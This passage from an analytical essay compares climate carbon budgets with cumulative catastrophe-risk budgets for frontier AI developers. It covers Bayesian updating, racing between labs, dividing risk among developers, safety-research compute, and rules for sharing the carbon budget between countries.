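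These thresholds are so high partly because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. An impersonal view would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, but Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. Someone who gives those generations much weight might accept only a much smaller risk, or a longer wait for better safety. Expected utility therefore doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable any more than a budget does, because people can still disagree about the values and forecasts used to set the ceiling.

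*Risk Contracts* replied, more practically, that a budget coordinates many actors who can't easily agree. Suppose someone accepts a one in 1,000 risk of destroying the world in return for a huge personal gain. If 1,000 people do the same, the probability of catastrophe is again 63 percent. Jones's planner weighs everyone's losses against everyone's gains, but a developer acting alone has no such duty, and its rivals and the public bear most of the risk it adds.

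This is a good argument for a common limit but a weaker one for a limit that never resets, because a public body could also coordinate developers by setting a budget for ten years and then deciding on the next one. During those ten years, the body would have to refuse requests to increase the budget if the only reason is that nothing has gone wrong. At the end, it could weigh the risks and benefits of the next decade afresh, while still considering the cumulative risk so that the renewals don't repeat the problem with yearly resets.

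### What survival can teach

Survival is a better reason to revise a budget when nobody knows the hazard. Suppose there are even odds that AI development carries no hazard or a 10 percent chance of catastrophe every year. The risk in the first year is half of 10 percent, or 5 percent. Each safe year slightly raises the odds that there is no hazard, because a safe year is slightly more likely in that case.

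After one year, the probability that the hazard is real is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 47 percent. The same calculation gives the later rows:

| Safe years so far | Probability that the hazard is real | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |

The activity is the same in every row, but a year of it uses about a fifth as much of a budget after 20 safe years as it does in the first year. This is because the safe years are evidence that the remaining risk is lower than people feared. Unlike in the refilling argument, past risk still counts against the budget. If everyone had known from the start that the hazard was 10 percent, they would have learned nothing from 20 safe years, and the next year would be as dangerous as the first.

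Uncertainty of this kind also lowers the total. The chance of catastrophe over ten years is 33 percent, rather than the 40 percent found by treating each year as a separate 5 percent risk, because if the hazard is absent in one year, it is absent in all of them. Adding up the average yearly hazards overstates the total, as it does when developers share a flaw.

Learning this way is very dangerous. It takes 21 safe years to bring the yearly risk just below 1 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe before then is about 45 percent. A regulator with a ceiling of 1 percent couldn't permit the first year. When the hazard is low enough to permit, safe years again provide almost no evidence about it. If no hazard and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year start out equally likely, ten safe years lower the probability that the hazard is real only from 50 to 49.75 percent.

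The result also depends on what people believed at the start. A comment in the online discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* assumes a constant but unknown risk of extinction per century, with every value from zero to 100 percent equally likely. The estimated risk for the first century is then one half. Updating in the same way as before lowers the estimate for the next century to one third after one safe century and one quarter after two. It falls this quickly mainly because the starting assumption was so pessimistic.

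Both examples also assume that the hazard stays constant, which is doubtful for AI because developers keep building stronger models. Years of safe experience with one model is weak evidence that a much more capable successor will be safe. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the monthly hazard starts at 0.0047 and grows about 255-fold, and three quarters of the total hazard arrives in the last three of 18 months. The risk of catastrophe is 75 percent at the outset and still about 65 percent after 15 safe months. A regulator who took those months as proof of safety would relax the rules just before the most dangerous period.

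### When one developer's risk depends on the others

Dividing a total among developers requires a way to measure how much of it each one uses. This is simple in principle for carbon dioxide, because a tonne emitted in Germany causes about the same warming whatever India does. India's policies may affect how much Germany emits, for example by making solar panels cheaper, but an inspector can still count Germany's emissions. A developer's hazard is harder to separate from what others do, because a rival's decision might cause a company to exceed its share.

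Racing is one reason. In Gan's model of competing labs, three labs racing at full speed produce a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule on research speed. The hazard per lab is about 0.46 in the race and 0.014 under the rule, so it is 33 times as high in the race. The labs have the same technology and differ only in how fast they go, which depends on what their rivals do. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the probability only to 53.6 percent. The factor of 33 is only illustrative, but it shows that an assessor can't rate one lab properly without considering how fast its competitors are going.

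Adding labs can also change the behaviour of those already there. Gan finds that if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. If each new lab brings its own fixed hazard, the labs may put less effort into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A share of the risk that was adequate for each of five labs could therefore be wrong when there are six, even before anyone reduces the shares to give the sixth lab one.

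Suppose that either of two developers working alone would add a hazard of 0.001 a year. When both are active, each cuts its testing short to stay ahead, which doubles its hazard to 0.002 and brings the total to 0.004. If either one shut down, the total would fall to 0.001. Each developer's marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk that would exist without it, is therefore 0.003. The two marginal risks sum to 0.006, which is more than the total hazard of 0.004.

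A shared flaw has the opposite effect. Suppose both developers' systems would fail in the same circumstances, with a probability of 0.2 percent. Shutting down either developer alone would leave the total risk at 0.2 percent, so each has a marginal risk of zero, and the marginal risks sum to zero rather than 0.2 percent. Carbon dioxide doesn't have this problem, because the warming that each country adds sums approximately to the total.

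Shared research makes it even harder to attribute hazard to individual developers. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level removes about 64 percent of the hazard from every later model. If a developer publishes its findings and others can use them, their hazards fall too. If five developers each have a hazard of 0.0002 a year and one publishes a method that halves everyone's, the total falls by 0.0005, but the publisher's own hazard falls by only 0.0001. A scheme that counted only each developer's own hazard would therefore give the publisher little reason to share the method.

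Publishing capability research can raise or lower the risk. One lab's discovery can make every other lab's models stronger and more dangerous. But Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which all labs publish such discoveries immediately. Because no lab can then get ahead and each bears all the hazard its research adds, they slow to the pace they would choose together. Actual releases fall short of this ideal because they are late and incomplete, and because foreign rivals can read them too. Even in the ideal case, the labs would advance a single shared frontier, and an assessor would struggle to divide its hazard among them.

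Some dangers might not belong to any single developer, since two companies' systems could each be safe alone but cause a catastrophe by interacting. The component limits in *CENTRY* have the same weakness, because keeping every part of an AI system within its limit doesn't guarantee that the total stays within its own. The budget also has to cover any risk that the division misses. If five developers each stay below 0.15 percent and interactions between their systems add 0.5 percent, the total could approach 1.25 percent, which exceeds a ceiling of 1 percent.

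A regulator could still make the shares add up by rating each developer under the worst conduct it can reasonably expect from the others, and by setting aside part of the budget for joint causes. Each of the two racing developers in the example would then need a share of 0.002 even if it promised to test carefully, because pressure from its rival might lead it to break that promise. By Boole's inequality, the total probability of catastrophe would stay within the ceiling. If one developer shut down, half of the other's share would go unused until the regulator revised the ratings.

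## How should a fixed total be spread over the years?

Once governments have agreed on a total, they must decide how much of it people may use each year. Climate planners do this with an emissions path, a series of yearly amounts that add up to the budget and end at net zero.

### Turning a carbon budget into yearly emissions

The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, slightly more than Forster and colleagues' 130 billion, and projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. If emissions instead fell to zero in a straight line, they would average half of today's level, so the budget would last twice as long. With a budget B and current emissions E, the time until emissions reach zero is T = 2B/E. That gives 6.9 years, with emissions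 falling by 6.2 billion tonnes every year.

The table shows what happens if people keep emitting at today's rate for a while before they start to cut:

| Years before cuts begin | Budget left by then (billion tonnes) | Cut needed per year (billion tonnes) | Years from now until zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 107 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 63 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 46.6 | 3.9 |

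Each year of delay also moves the date for reaching zero a year earlier. After three years of waiting, people would have to end all emissions within about 11 months. A larger budget leaves more room for delay. Forster and colleagues' budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C is 1,050 billion tonnes. At their 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, a straight line would reach zero in 50 years, with yearly cuts of 0.84 billion. After a ten-year wait, emissions would have to reach zero in 30 years, with yearly cuts of 1.4 billion.

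All these paths use the same total and cause about the same warming, but a late start shifts the effort to later generations and governments. Governments therefore have an incentive to promise a distant target and leave the cuts to their successors. The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act 2008 limits this by dividing the path into five-year carbon budgets, which the government must set about 12 years ahead. The budget for 2008–2012 was 3,018 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide equivalent. The budget for 2033–2037 is 965 million, even though it also covers the country's share of international flights and shipping. Five-year periods allow a mild winter to make up for a cold one without letting a government put off every cut. The government can borrow from the next period, but only up to 1 percent of that period's budget.

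### The German ruling

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 set yearly emission amounts up to 2030 but gave too little detail about later years. Several people, some of them very young, challenged it. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court found that this gap violated their fundamental rights (*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021). Clean Energy Wire's *German top court finds key climate legislation insufficient* quotes the court's finding that the provisions "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030".

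The court treated this as a matter of freedom as well as climate damage. Much of what people do, from heating a home to travelling, still causes emissions. If Germans use most of their budget before 2030, a later government can stay within it only by restricting these activities sharply, and the people it restricts will have had little say in the earlier choice.

The court required only that the legislature set out the later reductions in more detail by the end of 2022, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *ESG litigation* (2021) reports. It rejected the rest of the complaints and did not divide the budget between the periods before and after 2030. Knowing in advance how steep the cuts will be gives people time to prepare and lets voters see how heavy use of the budget now leads to steeper cuts later.

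### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project derived its example limit of 1 percent per company per month from its illustrative 75 percent risk for an 18-month transition at full speed. It supposes that the total risk could fall to around 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China, if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Divided over 54 company-months (three companies for 18 months), that is 0.0095, or roughly 1 percent, per company per month.

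If three companies each took the full 1 percent risk allowed every month for 18 months, the total over those 54 company-months would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent. But the transition would take 18 months only at full speed, and the rule is meant to slow it down. The group thinks the United States could delay by about a year without losing its lead, because China would need about that long to catch up if American development halted. With 12 extra months there would be 90 company-months, and the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent over 30 months, the monthly limit for each company would have to be about 0.57 percent. Adding a fourth company would also raise the total, from 42 to 52 percent over 18 months, even if all four complied.

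A rate cap, such as a limit on risk per month, doesn't limit the total unless it has an end date. Three companies that each took a 1 percent risk every month for ten years would together have about a 97 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Similarly, a permanent cap on yearly emissions at today's level would let warming continue indefinitely. Britain's five-year carbon budgets avoid this problem because they lead to net zero in 2050.

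A rate cap without an end date can still limit the total, but it must fall quickly enough, and falling every year is not sufficient. If regulators allow a hazard of 0.01 in the first year and halve it every year, the sum never exceeds 0.02. If they instead allow half of the first year's hazard in the second year, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum passes 0.05 in the 83rd year and keeps growing without limit.

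The AI Futures Project's endpoint is the arrival of AI that outdoes top human experts. The cap would limit the total only if companies reached that point on schedule and the danger then ended. The group also expects early months to be safer than later ones, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the 1 percent average. If companies used that full maximum every month, they would exceed 40 percent even within 18 months.

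A monthly limit still has two advantages over a total. Assessors can apply it without knowing how long the transition will last, and it stops a developer from using its entire share in one month. A regulator could use a total to limit the overall danger and a monthly limit to prevent bursts of risk.

### Why going slower can add risk

Emitting carbon more slowly is always an improvement while the slowdown lasts. But slowing AI development can increase the total risk, because state hazard (the risk from remaining in a dangerous situation) accumulates over time, while step hazard (the risk from making a particular transition) does not.

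Suppose developers pass through ten levels of capability. Each new level adds a step hazard of 0.005, and running the models at that level adds a state hazard of 0.001 a month. If developers spend two months at each level, the step hazards sum to 0.05 and the state hazards to 0.02, for a total of 0.07. If they spend four months at each level, the step hazards still sum to 0.05, but the state hazards double to 0.04 and the total rises to 0.09. In this example, going slower lowers the total only if people use the extra months to make the models safer and cut all the hazards by more than 22 percent.

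Similarly, a pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use keep adding state hazard. Waiting also exposes people to dangers unrelated to AI, such as asteroid strikes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts this as a disadvantage of delay, because a superintelligent AI might prevent such disasters.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress can lower the total risk. In the paper's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and civilisation passes through each level once. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the hazard accumulated there. Stopping is the worst choice, because any constant hazard above zero eventually makes catastrophe certain. Faster progress may raise this year's risk by bringing dangerous technologies sooner, but still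 lower the total.

In one simulation, where the yearly hazard is 0.1 percent and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent, jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In this version of the model, a planner also decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Richer societies give up more, so faster growth leads to strict safety policies sooner.

For step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, the total depends on how the monthly hazard changes with speed. If developers go twice as fast and the monthly hazard doubles, the total for a given advance stays the same, because the advance takes half as long. If the monthly hazard quadruples, the total doubles. Rushed testing could plausibly cause this kind of increase in AI development. If all the hazard comes from new steps, stopping permanently is safest, but going slowly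 may be no safer than going fast.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration of all technology, including safety measures. They also give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. In that case, the acceleration makes catastrophe certain when humanity could otherwise have survived. They add that their argument gives no reason to oppose regulating risky technologies. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That rate is for technology as a whole, so an AI regulator can't infer from it how fast frontier AI should advance. The counterexample may be closer to the regulator's problem, because companies can speed up AI capabilities without speeding up safety research to match.

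### How much safety research a ceiling requires

Whether slower AI development lowers the total therefore depends mostly on what people learn in the extra time. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models this directly. A lab divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed these receive 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the total supply doubles every six months. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the AI Futures Project's transition to 1 at its end. The monthly hazard is

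hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

where S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

The regulator must commit to a ceiling and a deadline without knowing how productive safety research will be. The ceiling limits the combined hazard from all developers to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline lets each level of capability arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, to prevent a rival from overtaking.

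Gan calculates whether a lab could keep both promises. Without safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so the hazard would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for full-speed development and 12 of delay. If safety research is only 57 percent as productive as assumed, the halvings take all 30 months, and below that level no plan can keep both promises.

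A workable plan needs safety research to be somewhat more productive, because the lab also has to build the models. In Gan's plan, the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of its supply instead of half. It puts the rest into safety research. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

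At that minimum, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and the loss comes early because they receive no services for the first 30 months. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the same plan leaves a risk of only 2 percent. A regulator who could be sure of that productivity could also choose a plan with 7.5 months of initial research, which leaves a risk of 8 percent but has a smaller loss, 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

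The ceiling alone guarantees much less than this. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months would give a 77.2 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan does better because its hazard stays below the ceiling until the end. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly, although the lab would need time to learn under that rule too.

These percentages depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower risk from 75 to 40 percent, using figures from the AI Futures Project. The plan also needs early safety research to remain useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge loses its value along the way, safety research has to be more productive than Gan assumes for the plan to work. If the full-speed transition takes 36 months instead of 18, the plan gives up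 43 percent of five-year services. Companies also seem unlikely to agree to serve no customers for two and a half years. The more dependable result is that a strict ceiling requires a minimum amount of learning, which may not fit into the time available.

Other rules fail in different ways when safety research is less productive than assumed. Under a risk ceiling, the delay grows. In Gan's simulations, a lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling falls 25 months behind if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how computing power is used leave the schedule unchanged but let the risk grow. The AI Futures Project suggests minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a rule that AI research may use only models that are at least several months old. If safety research achieves nothing,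 Gan's version of the minimum shares raises the probability of catastrophe 5.4 percentage points above the full-speed level, and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8 points. Both rules then add months of state hazard without any benefit.

### Safety research without a slowdown

Doing more safety research doesn't necessarily slow developers down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the extra computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves every date unchanged, whereas taking it from capability research delays stronger models. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also prolongs the state hazard. On balance, in Gan's scenario, a unit of computing power taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers, but it also delays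 the better services that customers would get from a finished system.

If customers can lose services worth up to about two months of the transition, the best plan that takes computing power only from them cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the plan cuts it to 14 percent. In both cases the cumulative hazard roughly halves, and slowing capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point. Most of the plan's safety research happens early, when the results can protect more of the later development and customers lose less because the models are weaker.

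A monthly risk limit gives developers little reason to start safety research early. In the full-speed scenario, the hazard doesn't reach Gan's ceiling until month 13.1, so a lab could comply for more than a year without any additional safety research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its assessments might reward companies for keeping near-term risk low without adequately rewarding long-run safety research. A limit on total risk would give a developer a reason to start at once, because research in the first month would reduce how much of its share it uses in every later month.

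### Should risk be saved for more capable systems?

Equal monthly shares are a poor fit for this pattern of danger. A cumulative hazard of 0.51 spread evenly over 18 months is 0.028 a month. In Gan's full-speed scenario, developers would use about a sixth of that in the first month, but by the end the hazard rate would be more than 40 times the allowed rate. A planner with a fixed total would therefore want to keep most of it for the later systems.

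Developers who save none of the total for later face a problem much like the one in the last rows of the carbon table. If they go at full speed for 15 months, they cover the first half of the capability range and use about 0.35 of the 0.51 total. That leaves 0.16 for the second half, where the full-speed hazard is 1.04, so they would have to make the rest of development more than six times safer than at full speed. If they had started reducing the hazard at the beginning, they could have met the same total by making all of development 2.7 times safer.

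The AI Futures Project argues that delay is most valuable late in the transition, when rushing is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. It criticises constant limits on research computing because they add most of the delay while capabilities are still low. But Gan finds that an early pause protects more of the development that follows. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

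The two views differ mainly in their assumptions about safety research. If this research becomes three times as productive by the end of the transition, and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start a pause in Gan's model moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, so waiting gains little even under assumptions that favour it.

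Saving risk is also harder than saving carbon. Coal left in the ground uses none of the budget, but a developer that stops training still adds hazard if it keeps its models running. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds a cumulative hazard of only 0.018. By the end of the full-speed path, the models in use carry a state hazard of 0.60 a month, so pausing for one month with those models running would use more than the entire budget of 0.51. A regulator who wanted to stop at that stage would have to make developers shut the models down. Developers also can't save hazard for later steps by skipping early ones, because each model helps build the next. They can save only the avoidable part, such as the hazard from running a dangerous model longer than necessary or releasing one before testing it properly.

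### What today's developers owe later ones

The German court's reasoning applies fairly directly to AI risk. If a ceiling of 1 percent covers ten years and today's developers use 0.9 percent in the first three, developers in the remaining seven will have to stop or take extraordinary precautions. They might be new companies that had no part in the earlier decisions. They could reasonably ask for the protection the court gave the German complainants, which was a published plan for the later years that shows how heavy early use would restrict them.

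Later developers have a weaker claim than later emitters do under a carbon budget. Unlike emitted carbon dioxide, a risk that has been survived does no further damage, so later developers lose out only because the regulator keeps counting it. If the transition takes only a year or two, most of the people living with the later restrictions also benefited from the earlier risk, and the dispute is between companies more than between generations.

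But developers do pass on things that change the actual danger. A stolen model may remain in circulation, and a published safety method can protect every later system. A fair rule would count these as well as the budget already used. Suppose the total hazard is 0.010 and the first developers use 0.006, but they also publish methods that halve the hazard of all later work. The remaining 0.004 then allows as much development as 0.008 would have without those methods, so their successors are as well off as if the first developers had used only 0.002 and published nothing. If the first developers had used 0.002 but let a dangerous model be stolen, their successors could have been worse off than in either of those cases.

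## How do countries divide a carbon budget?

No treaty divides the remaining carbon budget among countries. Members of the United Nations climate convention of 1992 agreed that they should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", but governments have never agreed on a formula for calculating each country's share from that principle. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. All the rules for dividing the budget are therefore proposals, and the same country's share can be large, small or negative depending on the rule.

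### The rules and their formulas

Grandfathering gives out shares in proportion to existing emissions. If B is the remaining budget,

share = B × (country's emissions ÷ world emissions)

Under one approach, a country that emits a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide today receives a tenth of the remaining budget. Van den Berg, van Soest and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways*, class this as a claim of acquired rights, based on custom and usage.

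Equal per capita shares follow population instead:

share = B × (country's population ÷ world population)

One way to divide a carbon budget is by population, on the reasoning that all people have the same claim to a good they hold in common. This requires a choice between current and projected population. Van den Berg and colleagues average the projected population over 2010–2100, which favours countries whose populations are still growing.

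Contraction and convergence moves from one of these rules to the other. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, promoted it from the 1990s. World emissions shrink each year along an agreed path, while emissions per person become equal by an agreed date. In any year before that date,

share of the year's emissions = (1 − c) × emissions share + c × population share

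where c rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the convergence date.

Historical responsibility gives smaller shares to countries that used more in the past. A common version adds past emissions to the remaining budget, gives every person an equal part of the sum, and then subtracts what each country has already emitted:

share = population share × (world's past emissions + B) − country's past emissions

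Some versions also discount old emissions. Van den Berg and colleagues use rates of 1.6 to 2.8 percent a year. At 2 percent, a tonne emitted a century ago counts for about a seventh of a tonne emitted today. They argue, among other reasons, that countries developing later can use better technology to produce more steel or cement for the same emissions, and that some of the old gas has left the air. The second reason fits poorly with a carbon budget, because warming depends on total emissions, regardless of when they occurred.

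Ability to pay asks for deeper cuts from those who can best afford them. It starts from a baseline, a forecast of what each country would emit without new climate policy. In the version that van den Berg and colleagues use,

percentage cut = average world cut × cube root of (country's income per person ÷ world average)

Each country's percentage cut is the global percentage cut multiplied by the cube root of the country's income relative to the average. The formula uses a cube root because each further cut costs more than the last. If the world has to cut 60 percent from its baseline, a country with twice the average income cuts about 76 percent and a country with a quarter of the average cuts about 38 percent. A final adjustment then makes the cuts add up to the right total.

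Priority for basic needs goes back to the philosopher Henry Shue's distinction between subsistence emissions and luxury emissions. Its best-known formula is greenhouse development rights:

share = country's baseline − (world baseline − B) × country's responsibility and capacity index

The index is a weighted combination of the country's shares of the world's past emissions and income. It counts only income above a development threshold of about $7,500 per person per year, so that poor people owe nothing, even in a rich country.

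Another way to protect basic needs is to guarantee a minimum first. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) treats the carbon budget like a bankrupt's estate, which is too small to cover every creditor's claim. Each country receives a fixed amount, or its whole claim if that is smaller, and the rest is divided in proportion to the remaining claims. The Premier League splits its broadcasting revenue similarly, paying some in equal shares to every club and some according to performance. To protect basic needs, the guaranteed amount would have to depend on population, because an amount suited to Luxembourg would be far too small for India.

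### The United States and India

The United States and India make a good test because they differ greatly in wealth and history. The Global Carbon Budget projects that in 2026 American fossil emissions will fall by 1.3 percent to about 4.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 14 tonnes per person, and India's will rise by 4.4 percent to about 3.3 billion tonnes, or 2.2 tonnes per person. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's population and India about 17.8 percent.

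CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, gives a remaining budget of 1,035 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for limiting warming to 2°C. This covers emissions from all sources, but the national figures leave out deforestation and other changes in land use. Those changes cause about 12 percent of current emissions, and setting aside the same share of the budget leaves about 913 billion tonnes for fossil emissions.

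Dividing the budget by historical responsibility also requires data on past emissions. The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) puts these at 435 billion tonnes for the United States, 66 billion for India and about 1,815 billion for the world. The shares below are in billions of tonnes, and the years show how long each share would last at current emission rates.

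| Rule | US share | Years | India's share | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 117 | 24 | 79 | 24 |
| Equal per capita | 38 | 8 | 163 | 49 |
| Historical responsibility since 1850 | −320 | none | 420 | 127 |

Grandfathering leaves every country the same number of years, because each country's share is proportional to its emissions. The years for India are somewhat misleading, since its emissions are growing. If they kept growing at 3.5 percent a year, their average rate over the past decade, India's equal per capita share would last 29 years and its historical share 49.

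The American share under historical responsibility is negative. Without any discounting, 4.2 percent of past and future emissions is 115 billion tonnes, and the country has already emitted 435 billion. The United States had a larger part of the world's population in the past, about 6 percent in 1950, but even if it had always had 6 percent, its share would still be negative, at about −290 billion tonnes. Counting land use would make the share more negative. According to Carbon Brief's *World’s biggest historic polluter*, the United States has caused more than a fifth of the 2,651 billion tonnes emitted from all human sources since 1850.

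To meet a negative share at home, the United States would have to remove 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, more than eight years of the world's fossil emissions, plus everything it emits from now on. According to the Global Carbon Budget, novel removal methods, which exclude conventional ones such as planting forests, currently offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions each year. A negative share is therefore in practice a debt that a country could settle only by paying for cuts elsewhere.

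The smaller budget for 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes before the deduction for land use. Grandfathering would leave the United States and India each about three and a half years of emissions at current rates. Equal per capita shares would leave the United States just over one year and India seven. Under historical responsibility, India's share is about 280 billion tonnes, more than twice what the whole world has left for fossil emissions. The shares still add up to the global budget because other countries have negative shares, so India could use its full share within that budget only if those countries made up the difference.

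### What larger comparisons found

Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, divided the world into ten regions and mixed grandfathering with equal per capita shares:

share = B × ((1 − w) × emissions share + w × population share)

With w = 0 the budget is divided purely by grandfathering, and with w = 1 purely by population. The budget was 1,400 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide from 2013, for an even chance of staying below 2°C. Allowing for the time it takes to turn growth into decline, the world as a whole would eventually have to cut emissions by 5.5 percent a year. Under grandfathering, most regions would need cuts close to that rate. Under equal per capita shares, the rates would range from 1.4 percent a year in Africa to more than 15 percent in North America.

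An even mixture (w = 0.5) raised North America's required rate by about 30 percent compared with grandfathering and lowered Africa's by about 70 percent. Raupach and colleagues concluded that some such mixture was the most viable option, because poor regions gain proportionally much more than rich ones lose. This is a judgement about what governments might accept, and someone who thinks rich regions should carry the larger burden could draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. China's required rate was high under every mixture, mainly because its emissions were growing fast at the time.

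The study also compared counting what a country's own factories emit with counting the emissions from making what its consumers buy, including imports. Counting by consumption lowered the emissions of exporters such as China by up to 20 percent but changed the required rates only a little. Using present instead of future population also made little difference. Counting past emissions made a large difference, because the developed regions had already used nearly all of their shares or exceeded them.

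Van den Berg and colleagues compared a wider set of rules for six large countries and the European Union. Their main budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes for 2011–2100 gave a better than two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C. The American share ranged from below −300 billion tonnes under greenhouse development rights to 160 billion under grandfathering. Under greenhouse development rights, China and India together received more than 80 percent of the world's budget.

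A smaller budget widened the gap between countries' allocations under greenhouse development rights, but narrowed it under most of the other rules. Greenhouse development rights gave India 820 billion tonnes more than the United States when the total budget was 1,000 billion tonnes, and 925 billion more when it was 400 billion. The formula subtracts part of the world's required cut from each country's baseline, so a tighter limit means a larger cut to divide, and most of that cut goes to rich countries.

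Choices within a single rule also changed the results greatly. In a questionnaire answered by nine co-authors from different countries, four wanted to count historical emissions from 1850, when industrialisation was under way, three from 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, and two from 1970. Under greenhouse development rights, starting in 1990 instead of 1850 gave the United States and the European Union 90 to 100 billion tonnes more each, and China 95 billion less. The method of calculation also affected the shares. When van den Berg and colleagues calculated year by year, letting responsibilities shift after 2030, the American share was about −150 billion tonnes instead of −300 billion.

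They also looked at the cheapest way to meet the global limit, in which every country cuts emissions until cutting one more tonne would cost the same everywhere. That path allowed the United States, the European Union and Japan more emissions than any rule except grandfathering. Minimising the world's total cost therefore doesn't divide emissions fairly under most of the rules, unless some countries also pay others.

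### The argument over grandfathering

Grandfathering is easy to apply. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) uses it to divide several environmental limits among countries, and lists simplicity, available data and ease of negotiation among the method's advantages. Existing use can also reflect differences in need, since dry regions need more water and cold countries need more heating.

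Its defenders also appeal to expectations. People bought houses far from their work and utilities built power stations when nobody limited emissions, and a sudden limit makes these investments worthless. Raupach and colleagues estimated what existing power stations, vehicles and other equipment would emit over their normal lives. In North America, Europe and China, these emissions alone exceeded the equal per capita share of the 2°C budget. The philosopher Carl Knight argues that people in high-emitting countries typically lose more in moving to a given low level of emissions, so moral views based on how well off people end up imply that they should get somewhat larger shares than otherwise similar people elsewhere. He thinks this may matter most among rich countries.

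Luc Bovens gave a different defence of grandfathering in a 2011 essay, drawing on John Locke's theory of property. For Locke, people may take land from the commons by working it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Early industrial countries used the atmosphere when there seemed to be plenty of room for everyone, and they invested heavily on that basis. Bovens argues that this established use carries some moral weight when a commons becomes scarce and a government has to limit its use. Fishing authorities often act on a similar idea when they set quotas according to past catches. Bovens defends only limited grandfathering, not a permanent right to the present pattern of emissions.

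The last argument in its favour is political. No division will work unless countries with high emissions agree to it, and few governments would accept cuts of 15 percent a year or a debt of 320 billion tonnes.

The main objection is that grandfathering rewards past pollution. If two countries have the same population and income, but one halved its emissions ten years ago while the other did nothing, grandfathering gives the first country half as much as the second. It also gives the average Indian less than a sixth of the average American's share, and India would have to develop within that limit.

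Simon Caney, a political philosopher, rejects grandfathering as unjust for similar reasons. *Cascading biases against poorer countries*, a 2018 comment by Sivan Kartha and colleagues, objects to studies that list grandfathering beside equal per capita shares as one more view of equity. In 2021, Lavanya Rajamani and colleagues excluded both grandfathering and the cheapest global path from their ranges of fair national shares because they found no support for either in the principles of international environmental law.

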